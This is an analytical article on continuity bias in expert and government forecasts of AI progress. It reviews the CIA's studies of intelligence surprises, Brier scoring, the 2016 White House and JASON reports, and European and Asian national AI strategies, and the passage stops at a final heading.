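# Continuity bias in official and expert assessments of AI capability growth, 2015 to 2025

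## Continuity bias and how forecasts are scored

Continuity bias is a systematic tendency to expect the future to resemble the present or recent past more than it turns out to. The idea comes from the study of intelligence failures, in which government analysts did not foresee a war or revolution. Critics now often say that people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) make the same error. Between 2015 and 2025, governments, expert panels, surveyed researchers and professional forecasters stated how fast they expected AI to advance, and many of their statements can now be checked. Forecasters often underestimated progress in language models and in AI for mathematics and coding, but many greatly overestimated progress in self-driving cars and software for reading medical scans. The claim that experts always underestimate AI therefore needs testing, which requires defining what it means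 to expect continuity and distinguishing a bad forecast from an unlucky one.

### The CIA's review of its own surprises

In April 1982 William Casey, who headed the CIA as Director of Central Intelligence, recommended a course that would teach analysts from the agency's own successes and failures. He also had a Senior Review Panel, which reviewed the agency's past work. Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, an essay by a CIA analyst, says the panel was created in 1983, but the CIA's *Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Performance on Soviet Oil Production* (1982) shows it was working by June 1982. The panel's best-known study examined judgments analysts had made just before large historical shifts or surprises. Brill's *Cold War Intelligence*, a collection of declassified documents, lists the original as a secret memo to the Director, dated 16 December 1983. Willis Armstrong,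 William Leonhart, William McCaffrey and Herbert Rothenberg published it as *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting* in the fall 1984 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal.

A single-outcome forecast describes one future and no alternatives. According to Bobby W., the panel traced the most significant faulty estimates to forecasts of this kind, which rested on the prevailing wisdom of the day and led to a "prejudice toward continuity". It follows fairly directly that analysts should be made to write down more than one outcome. The CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), a memo on the course that Casey had wanted, lists challenging assumptions and projecting multiple outcomes among the reforms the leadership was urging on analysts. Students on the course heard a presentation based on the panel's study and then worked through three failures: Cuba in 1962,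 the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1978–79.

Jack Davis, who ran that course until 1992, later explained in an essay how the prejudice develops in people who know their subject well (reprinted in Bruce, 2016, *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*). An experienced analyst has a mental model of how a country usually behaves and uses it to interpret ambiguous evidence. In 1973, the analysts' model was that Egypt would not start a war before it had rebuilt its air force. The supervisor of the military analysts recalled that they had been alert to the possibility of war but had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it came, they waited for another, and then another, and by then the war had begun. Each step seems reasonable because each new piece of evidence was too weak on its own to overturn the model, but nobody considered the evidence as a whole.

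Davis's "paradox of expertise" is that deeper knowledge can make continuity bias worse, because an expert has more to unlearn. In August 1978, a senior CIA analyst who spoke Farsi and had worked on Iran for more than twenty years said the country was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. The shah fell five months later. In November 1989, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall would probably stay up for some time when an aide suggested that he turn on the television, which was showing the Wall being opened.

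Neither Davis nor Bobby W. concludes that analysts should stop expecting continuity. Davis points out that events mostly keep moving in the direction in which they were already moving, so that the expert's model regularly gives satisfactory answers, and Bobby W. holds that analysts who extrapolate from the present do quite well. (How well such rules do across many fields is a separate question, with a literature of its own.)

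The panel's evidence is also limited because the panel picked judgments that came before surprises, and a surprise is by definition a break with what people expected. Suppose an analyst gives each of a hundred countries a 5 percent chance of revolution this year, and five revolutions occur. The estimates were well calibrated, but a reviewer who looks only at the five revolutions will find that every estimate leaned toward stability, and may well conclude that the analyst was biased. A study that selects cases this way can show what failures have in common, but not how often the expectation of continuity fails or whether analysts hold it too strongly. The same limit applies to any list of famous cases in which someone underrated AI.

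### No-change forecasts and trend forecasts

A chart in the CIA course material lists a prejudice toward the continuity of trends among the obstacles to good analysis. Discussions of AI often conflate this with a broader prejudice toward things staying as they are.

Suppose the best AI system scored 5 last year on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare systems, and the best system this year scores 10. A no-change forecast assumes that a quantity will stay at its present level, so it predicts 10 for next year. A trend forecast assumes that the quantity will keep changing at its recent rate, which is ambiguous here. It predicts 15 if the rate is a gain of five points a year, or 20 if the rate is a doubling each year. If the score in fact reaches 30, all three predictions are too low, and if progress stops, the no-change forecast is correct.

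| Forecast | Predicted score | Error if the score reaches 30 | Error if the score stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 too low | none |
| Trend, equal steps | 15 | 15 too low | 5 too high |
| Trend, doubling | 20 | 10 too low | 10 too high |

If the score reaches 30, all three forecasters guessed too low, and all three assumed some kind of continuity. But the forecaster who said 20 expected the score to double in a year, and would probably have sounded rash to colleagues at the time. It is a mistake to say that the forecasters who said 10 and 20 both assumed nothing would change. A critic who accuses a panel of continuity bias has to say which kind of continuity the panel assumed.

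In the last column, where progress stalls, the trend forecasters expect too much because they expected the recent trend to continue. Continuity bias, as defined above, can therefore produce overestimates as well as underestimates. An enthusiast who extends three good years into the next ten may have the same bias as a sceptic who sees no reason to expect change.

Two data points fit both a rule of equal steps and a rule of doubling exactly, so a forecaster needs a longer series, or some theory of what drives the score, to prefer one. On a test marked out of 100, a doubling rule must also fail near the top, even if the systems keep improving, because a score that has gone 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 cannot double again.

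### Calibration and the Brier score

The error in a forecast of a quantity has a size and a direction. Many forecasts instead give the probability of an event, and a probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent is never plainly right or wrong about a single event. One can check a set of such forecasts for calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent probability happen about one time in ten.

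The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer every time. For a single event that happens, a forecast of 10 percent scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and a forecast of 50 percent does much better, at 0.25.

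The two forecasters' ranking can reverse over a series of events. Suppose that each judges ten events and only one happens. The forecaster who said 10 percent each time scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09. The one who said 50 percent each time scores 0.25 throughout. The 10 percent forecaster has a much better record despite the one large miss, and was perfectly calibrated. If three of the ten events happen, that forecaster's average rises to 0.25, the same as the 50 percent forecaster's, and if four happen it rises to 0.33.

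Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before achieving one, and writers on technology often cite this as a blunder. A contribution to *Failures in technology forecasting*, an online discussion, notes that if Fermi meant about 10 percent, his judgment may have been sound, since events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, similarly argues that an intelligence judgment that turned out wrong was not necessarily unreasonable. People who already know the outcome find this hard to keep in mind.

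Repeated errors in one direction are better evidence of bias than a single error. If each forecast is a median, meaning the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it, unbiased forecasts should be too low about half the time. The probability that ten independent, unbiased forecasts would all be too low by chance is 1 in 1,024, while the probability for at least eight of the ten is about 5.5 percent.

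This argument depends heavily on the forecasts being independent, and forecasts about AI seldom are. Ten forecasts about ten language benchmarks over the same two years may all fail because of one unexpected advance, which makes them closer to one surprise than to ten. Selection also distorts the record, since people remember and repeat the striking misses. A convincing case for bias would need forecasts made at different times about different things, collected before anyone knew the outcomes.

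Forecasts made in words are harder to score. The analyst who denied that Iran was in a pre-revolutionary situation gave no probability. If the analyst privately put the chance of revolution at 30 percent, the score for that judgment is 0.49; at 1 percent it is 0.98, about as bad as a forecast can be. The written denial is consistent with either. Bobby W. holds that analysts who habitually write in terms that nobody can later check are neglecting their duties and will have to change their approach. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that agencies must predict things that may be inherently unpredictable and are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats, which encourages gestures of reform instead of real reform. They propose that political opponents agree on transparent measures of accuracy. No such agreement governed most official statements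 about AI, so a later reader often has to decide what would have made a statement wrong.

### Capability, deployment and the pace of AI

A forecast can also be ambiguous about whether it predicts capability or deployment. Capability is what an AI system can do when people test it. Deployment is the use of a system in ordinary work or public life, which depends on reliability, regulation and cost. The two can differ so much that a forecaster is too cautious about one and too hopeful about the other in the same sentence.

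*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this gap. When researchers wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. About a year later, the best models had overtaken the experts. However, test scores can overstate a system's ability, because some models' training data included the test material and because test questions are usually shorter and more clearly defined than real work. In one comparison on research-engineering tasks, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

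The time horizon is an attempt to measure AI capability in units that are meaningful outside a test. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still gave the doubling time as seven months.

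At that rate the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so continuity forecasts can differ widely. If the horizon is 60 minutes today, it was about 18 minutes a year ago. For next year, a no-change forecast gives 60 minutes, a forecast that adds the same number of minutes as last year gives about 102, and a forecast that assumes the same doubling time gives about 197. A forecaster who assumes equal steps will fall short every year for as long as the doubling lasts, and by a growing margin.

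METR's 50 percent time horizon provides little direct evidence about deployment. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a quarter as long. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and research engineering, so the doubling time may not hold for driving or nursing.

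The main dates against which to read forecasts from this period are these:

- February 2019: OpenAI, an American AI company, announces GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) able to write passable paragraphs.
- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, over a hundred times larger, which can pick up a new task from a few examples.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and within two years 39.4 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 report using generative AI, according to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite.
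- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which does well on many professional and academic examinations.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers.
- July 2025: Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scores 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an officially certified gold-medal standard, a year after the company's systems had scored 28 with human help in formalizing the problems.
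- Late 2026: the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, while robots, by a count published earlier in the year, succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks.

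## The White House report of 2016 and the JASON study of 2017

In October 2016, more than two years before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the White House published a forecast about general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The forecast appeared in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which surveyed the field and made recommendations for government and industry. A subcommittee drawn from across the federal government prepared the report after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments.

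John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, signed the cover letter on 12 October. They expected machines to overtake people at more and more individual tasks, but thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence in the next 20 years. In the body of the report, the council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

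The 20 years end in October 2036, so nobody can score the forecast yet. In late 2026, about halfway through, no system has that breadth, even after the recent proofs in mathematics. The council's reasons are easier to judge, because some of them concerned how AI would develop in the meantime.

### The "broad chasm" and the record of optimism

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate general AI from narrow AI, its term for systems that each address one application, such as translation or a strategic game. Many decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. The council explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a toolkit rather than a single technique, and that each application seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not apply one solution to many problems. If that is right, even very fast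 progress at Go does not bring general AI any closer.

The council's other reason was that AI researchers had been too optimistic before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early predictions about machine translation were also far too hopeful. The council warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well must have much wider abilities.

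That warning was sound about chess programs, but the history is weaker evidence about dates than it looks. Simon's error shows that an expert's prediction can be decades too early, but it does not show how far away general AI was in 2016. According to the council, machine translation disappointed for decades and then became usable within several years, which gives little reason to expect slow progress to stay slow. The council also noted that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised AI experts. On a popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. Experts had therefore erred in both directions, but the council cited only the optimistic errors in its case about general AI.

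The council made a trend forecast for narrow AI and something close to a no-change forecast for the gap between narrow and general AI. The two kinds of forecast are the same when the past trend is flat, and the council believed the gap had not changed. It also had reason to doubt any forecast that long, since it cited a review by Carrie Mullins of the consulting firm Tauri Group that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

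The expert consensus that the council reported also appears in public comments to the White House. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected some of these comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The main American association of AI researchers had written that most of them were skeptical about superintelligent AI, and the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had called it decades away and perhaps unattainable. After the council's report came out, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, praised the council for bringing "a note of sanity" to the debate and saw no sign that the disappointing progress in general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

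Hibbard (2016) dissented in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, arguing that the council had played down the technology, perhaps to avoid alarming the public. He pointed out that the richest data companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people do. This turned out to be the right place to look, but he gave no dates, so his essay is no easier to score than the consensus he attacked.

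### The survey by Müller and Bostrom

The council itself cited a survey with much shorter odds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the answers of 170 people to a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013. The questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person. (Later surveys use the same term for something more demanding.) Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. These were the median answers:

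| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

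The medians leave out people who answered "never". Seven respondents did so for the 50 percent question and 28 for the 90 percent question.

A straight line between the overall median dates for 10 and 50 percent gives about a 41 percent chance of HLMI by 2036, and the same rough calculation for the most-cited authors gives about 28 percent. "Very unlikely" normally means much less than either, so the survey the council cited supported a more guarded forecast than the council made. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5 percent. If general AI has not arrived by October 2036, the council's Brier score for this forecast will be 0.0025 (lower is better), against 0.17 for a forecast of 41 percent. If it has arrived, the scores will be about 0.90 and 0.35.

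The council had some reason to discount the survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a later survey of AI and robotics experts, objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the largest group came from conferences devoted to general AI. People who attend such conferences probably expect general AI sooner than their colleagues do. But this explains only part of the gap, since the most-cited authors also gave general AI much better odds than the council did.

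Another poll looks closer to the council's view. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. The two polls may disagree less than their headline results suggest, because superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI and Etzioni's respondents picked a single period, while Müller and Bostrom's gave probabilities. Someone who thinks 2050 is the most likely date can still see a one-in-four chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, but a single-choice question doesn't record this.

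### Three signs that general AI may be near

At its workshops, the council asked researchers how a government could recognize that general AI was approaching. The researchers tended to give three answers, all of which can now be compared with what happened. The council set no thresholds, so the dates below are judgments.

| Sign | Example from 2016 | When language models met it |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | November 2022 to March 2023, for work done in text; the robot does not exist |
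| One method does what previously took several | None | May 2020 within language; March 2023 for text and images together |
| Transfer learning: skill at one task speeds up the learning of others | Skill at English–Spanish translation helps with Chinese–French, or with writing poetry in Russian | May 2020 for the ability; November 2022 for the example |

Researchers mentioned transfer learning more often than any other challenge. In 2019, GPT-2 could already translate and summarize, though badly, without training for either task. In 2020, GPT-3 extended this to many more tasks because it could learn from a few examples. By the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a user could ask one system to translate Chinese into French and then to write a poem in Russian, though the poems were often poor.

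The match is approximate. The council imagined a model that learned one pair of languages and carried the skill over to others, whereas language models learn from a huge body of text in many languages, which already contains Russian poems. Some of what looks like transfer therefore comes from the breadth of their training. But the practical point of the example was that new tasks would take much less work, and that did happen.

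GPT-3 also used a single method for translation, question answering and summarization, which had been separate lines of research with separate systems. GPT-4, presented in March 2023, accepted images as well as text. This consolidation is the most direct evidence in the record against the footnote about the toolkit, because it removed the reason for thinking that progress on narrow tasks could not lead to general capability.

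It is less clear whether the first sign has appeared. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could draft a letter, explain a contract or plan a trip, all broad and loosely structured tasks by any 2016 standard. But the researchers' example was a housecleaning robot, and robots in 2026 still fail at most household tasks. An official who watched only for that robot would have had nothing to report in 2023.

Language models had met two of the signs by 2020 and much of the third by 2023. Anyone who took the list seriously in 2016 therefore had reason by 2020 to reconsider the estimate that general AI was "at least decades" away. This did not mean that general AI was imminent, since the researchers may have been wrong about what foreshadows it.

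### The advice on monitoring

The National Science and Technology Council planned for its estimate to be revisited. In Recommendation 10 it asked its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on the state of the field, and to update the list of milestones as knowledge and expert opinion changed. In Recommendation 11 it advised the government to monitor AI in other countries, and in Recommendation 12 it asked companies to keep the government informed of their general progress, including the likelihood that they would soon reach a milestone. In an interview that autumn, excerpted by MIRI, President Obama similarly saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. He placed general intelligence three or five decades away, if it came at all.

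This advice was sensible, because forecasters who expect continuity can limit the damage from being wrong by deciding in advance what would change their forecast. But the council gave no schedule for the reports and did not say how officials should respond if a milestone was reached. The administration also had only 100 days left in office.

Later governments adopted parts of the idea in other forms. In 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on AI to coordinate federal policy, and Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, which compared American and Chinese progress. The closest measure to Recommendation 12 was President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of these efforts was built around the 2016 milestones, and the subcommittee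 did not become known for any public series of reports on them.

The council correctly identified one obstacle to monitoring progress, warning that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training, citing competition as one reason.

### The JASON study for the Defense Department

In the summer of 2016 the Defense Department put similar questions to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON's report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in January 2017. JASON was enthusiastic about deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, and called its effect over the previous five years revolutionary. But the group saw "no present signs of any corresponding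 revolution in AGI" and thought that the new techniques might affect general AI only modestly.

The Defense Department asked JASON whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines with a general ability to acquire knowledge. JASON answered that they generally had not, because progress remained specific to each domain. It advised the department to keep its spending on general AI modest and to put more into systems that assist people.

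The argument rested partly on games. A 1997 newspaper article had predicted that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks, reinforcement learning and a massive search through possible moves, but JASON did not see this as a breakthrough in general machine cognition. People had thought that chess and Go required general intelligence, but specialized systems won at both without it. This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from a victory at a game, but it does not show that deep learning would stay specialized.

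The 2017 JASON study includes an illustration of a street musician and passers-by. No system of the time could discuss whether one of the passers-by was about to leave a tip, and JASON counted this among the abilities that might need general intelligence. It added that a future data set covering enough of human life could allow deep learning to answer such questions. Models trained on very large collections of text and images later became able to answer them in roughly this way.

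JASON did not anticipate how much larger the networks would become. It estimated that training a network could take between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations, and observed that researchers chose sizes they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. Because gains from chip manufacturing were slowing, it expected most further improvement to come from better chip designs and leaner networks. Three years later, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times the top of JASON's range. JASON had noticed that the most advanced research increasingly needed the resources of large organizations, but did not consider what would happen if those organizations spent far more.

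The statement that nobody could see a revolution in general AI is defensible as a description of January 2017. But the expectation that deep learning would contribute little to general AI has held up badly, since every general-purpose language model in the timeline above is a deep neural network.

JASON erred in the opposite direction about self-driving cars. The first page of its summary said that deep learning had made them practical and that they were now limited "less by technology than by policy". JASON repeated the point later and called the situation surprising. Technical problems held the cars back for years afterward.

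The same study contains a much better forecast. In a chapter on military uses, JASON concluded from civilian experience that driverless ground vehicles would take "at least a decade of challenging work". Their performance was only then becoming acceptable in benign conditions, and very many cases, such as snow, misleading lane markings and careless children, each needed an engineering solution. JASON thought some form of driver assistance was more likely than full autonomy. The study's summary presents the technology as ready, and a busy official would have had to reach page 53 to learn that it was not.

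The White House report was also more careful about the safety of self-driving cars. The National Science and Technology Council noted that American drivers have about one fatal accident for every 100 million miles, and called matching that rate a "formidable challenge" for automated vehicles. By then, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.5 million miles. Over that distance, even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have caused only 0.15 deaths on average, so the absence of deaths was very little evidence of whether the cars were safe enough.

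JASON was too cautious about general AI and too hopeful about cars, perhaps because it judged each by recent visible progress, which was fast for cars and hard to see for general AI. Another possible explanation depends on what driving requires. *new article from oren etzioni*, a forum summary of a later article by Etzioni, lists fully self-driving cars among the warning signs that general AI is close. If driving in all conditions needs something near general intelligence, JASON's two claims were inconsistent, because cars could not have been almost ready while general AI was remote. If driving is instead a narrow problem with a very long list of rare cases, the claims were consistent, but the one about cars was still wrong.

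### Stanford's outlook to 2030

For its view of general AI, JASON relied on a panel convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to assess the field every few years for a century. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), describes how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The 17-member panel found no cause to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and did not expect anyone to develop machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future.

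JASON quoted this passage as the conclusion of a broad set of prominent researchers. The White House report also cites the panel, and Etzioni, who ran the poll of AI fellows, was one of its members. These documents drew on overlapping groups of experts within a few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. If those experts all missed something, every document would have missed it too.

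The panel's central claim about the technology was that no "general purpose" AI existed and that every application needed years of focused research and its own careful construction. This was true in 2016, and the panel assumed it would still be true in 2030. But it had stopped being true by 2023, when a programmer could build a usable tool for summarizing documents or answering customers by writing instructions for an existing language model, sometimes in an afternoon.

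The AI100 panel was as hopeful about transport as JASON's summary was. It wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020. The history it gave helps explain this optimism. In 2004 no team finished a driverless race through a desert, but by 2012 Google had driverless cars on city streets. Few people had predicted such progress, and the panel seems to have concluded that it would continue at that pace. This optimistic form of continuity bias misled the panel because the remaining problems were harder.

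The panel's forecast for home robots has proved much more accurate. Despite early hopes for many kinds of household robot, few besides vacuum cleaners had succeeded, and the panel expected technical limits and the cost of reliable hardware to keep robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. Ten years later, home robots are still mostly limited to such uses.

The JASON study also expected some older forms of AI to return as researchers ran into the limits of pure deep learning. The evidence for this is mixed. In mathematics, for example, Google DeepMind's systems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad combined neural networks with formal logic, an older approach. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think did better while working in ordinary language.

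## National AI strategies in Europe and Asia, 2017 to 2019

The American reports of 2016 and 2017 mainly assessed the technology, while the strategies that European and Asian governments wrote next dealt more with money, skills and industry. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) noted in *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that China, France and Japan had all announced comprehensive plans for AI research and development by July 2018. The strategies contain few explicit forecasts, but the governments had to decide what AI was and what it would need, and those decisions can be compared with what happened.

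China's State Council, or cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English in *Full Translation*. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018) after an inquiry, and could only advise the British government. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) and the *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the European Commission drew up with the EU's member states, both set out public spending. All four policy documents appeared before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

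| Document | What AI is | General AI | Language and many-task systems | Main dated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | No definition; a "new generation" with features such as deep learning | No target or date | Language understanding "at the core" of one line of research | Core industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, 1 trillion by 2030 |
| House of Lords, April 2018 | Technologies for tasks that otherwise need human intelligence | "Little to no progress" | Separate language tools for separate jobs | None for capability |
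| Germany, November 2018 | Methods for solving specific problems | Outside the strategy, as "strong" AI | One of five areas covers language, images and gestures | €3 billion by 2025 |
| EU, December 2018 | Systems that act with some autonomy toward specific goals | No mention | Translation, chatbots, language data | National strategies by mid-2019; investment rising to €20 billion a year |

### Narrow AI, general AI and the gap between them

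The Lords committee used the British government's definition of AI, which covers technologies for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as speech recognition and translation. It added that current systems can usually learn. Unless it stated otherwise, the committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI. It saw "little to no progress" on general AI, citing only a written submission by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

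The German government divided AI into "strong" AI, which equals or exceeds human intellect, and "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and it built its strategy on the weak kind. It listed five areas: automated deduction and proof, software that holds expert knowledge, pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction with people through language, images and gestures. The Commission also based its definition on specific goals. It explained that once a system performs well, it can help automate decisions "in the same domain", for example by learning from a network's data to spot attacks on that network.

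These definitions fitted the systems of 2018, but the British and German versions had no category between narrow systems and a machine that would be, in the committee's words, "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell between the two. By 2026 a single language model could write proofs for a computer to check, answer questions as an expert would, recognize patterns in images and hold a conversation, which covers four of Germany's five areas.

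The State Council gave no definition, but described a new stage of AI with features such as deep learning, human–machine collaboration and "swarm intelligence", roughly the pooled effort of many people or machines. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the science vice-minister Wang Zhigang gave a similar list. The State Council also wanted research on combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". No European government in this group aimed so high, but the phrase describes a research goal with no date, so neither it nor Germany's silence is a forecast.

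France and Japan also planned for AI sector by sector. In the French report of March 2018, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, described AI broadly, as an attempt to understand and reproduce human cognition, but recommended that the government concentrate on health, the environment, transport and defence. Japan's strategy of March 2017 had a roadmap in which AI would serve separate fields until about 2020 and spread across fields by 2025 to 2030. The Japanese timing was quite good, but the planners expected the fields to come together as organizations shared data and connected their services. Instead, one kind of model turned out to work in most of the fields.

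### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords appointed its committee on AI on 29 June 2017, and the committee published its report on 16 April 2018. It called for written evidence in July and received 223 submissions, then held 22 sessions with 57 witnesses between October and December. Members also visited DeepMind, Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory, two start-ups and the BBC, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The five questions that guided the inquiry concerned everyday life, opportunities, risks, public engagement and ethics, and none was about what AI would be able to do by a given date.

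Many witnesses who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee warned against exaggeration. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Wallace (2017) dismissed fears ranging from job losses and bias to human extinction as hyperbolic. Many AI researchers told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had made the public too fearful. They had an interest in saying so, since some worried about a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Other witnesses, Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, said that scientists themselves exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants.

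The last session, on 19 December 2017, dealt with public narratives about AI. UK Parliament's *What do the public need to know about AI?* (2017) lists the historian David Edgerton of King's College London among the witnesses. According to Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*, Edgerton called talk of a fourth industrial revolution "just reheated rhetoric from years ago". To make the point, he read a long passage from Harold Wilson's 1963 speech on the "white heat" of technology, which would have served just as well in 2017. He argued that hype had led to massive over-investment in supersonic flight and atomic energy, and that such enthusiasm produces scientists and engineers for whom there are no jobs. He said that telling people their children must learn AI techniques "for a future that might never happen" would be a disservice. He expected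 Brexit to matter much more to those children's job prospects.

Edgerton was right that the rhetoric was old, but politicians talk this way about technologies that succeed as well as those that fail, so its age is little evidence about AI. He also picked disappointments as his examples, the reverse of the CIA panel's selection problem. A fair list would also include computers and mobile phones. He made no dated claim about what AI would do, so there is no prediction to score.

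The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had worked on AI 30 years earlier, told the same session that he was also "deeply suspicious" of it. But he was impressed by recent machine learning and spoke of its "extraordinary feats". His favorable view of recent machine learning was a better guide than his suspicion because it was based on what the systems could do, not on how people talked about them.

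The committee concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed a world without work and the prospect of superintelligent machines, and it believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was a fair description of April 2018 but less good as guidance for the next few years, since a reader could easily take it to mean that the more dramatic possibilities were remote.

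One passage shows how fast the line between fantasy and reality moved. The committee remarked that popular culture might lead people to imagine AI as a "disembodied voice able to assist seamlessly with a range of tasks", and said this was not a true reflection of its present capability. ChatGPT was doing something close to this in writing four and a half years later, and OpenAI added spoken conversation in September 2023. (It made many mistakes, so "seamlessly" would be generous.)

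The report's predictions about everyday applications were more accurate. It opens with an imagined day in which a forged video shows an MP attacking her party leader, a scam email imitates a partner's writing style, software summarizes legal documents, and the helpful person on a bank's telephone line turns out to be a program. The committee thought such applications were in use or imminent, and all of these became familiar within a few years. But it pictured each as a separate product, and by 2023 one language model could write the scam email and summarize the legal documents.

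The committee also recalled the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after researchers had promised too much. It expected investment to persist this time but doubted that the excitement would last indefinitely. No winter had come by late 2026. In October 2023 another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, questioned experts about large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee later opened an evidence session by describing a global race to build and control the most advanced systems (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

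### Language systems and the evidence of late 2018

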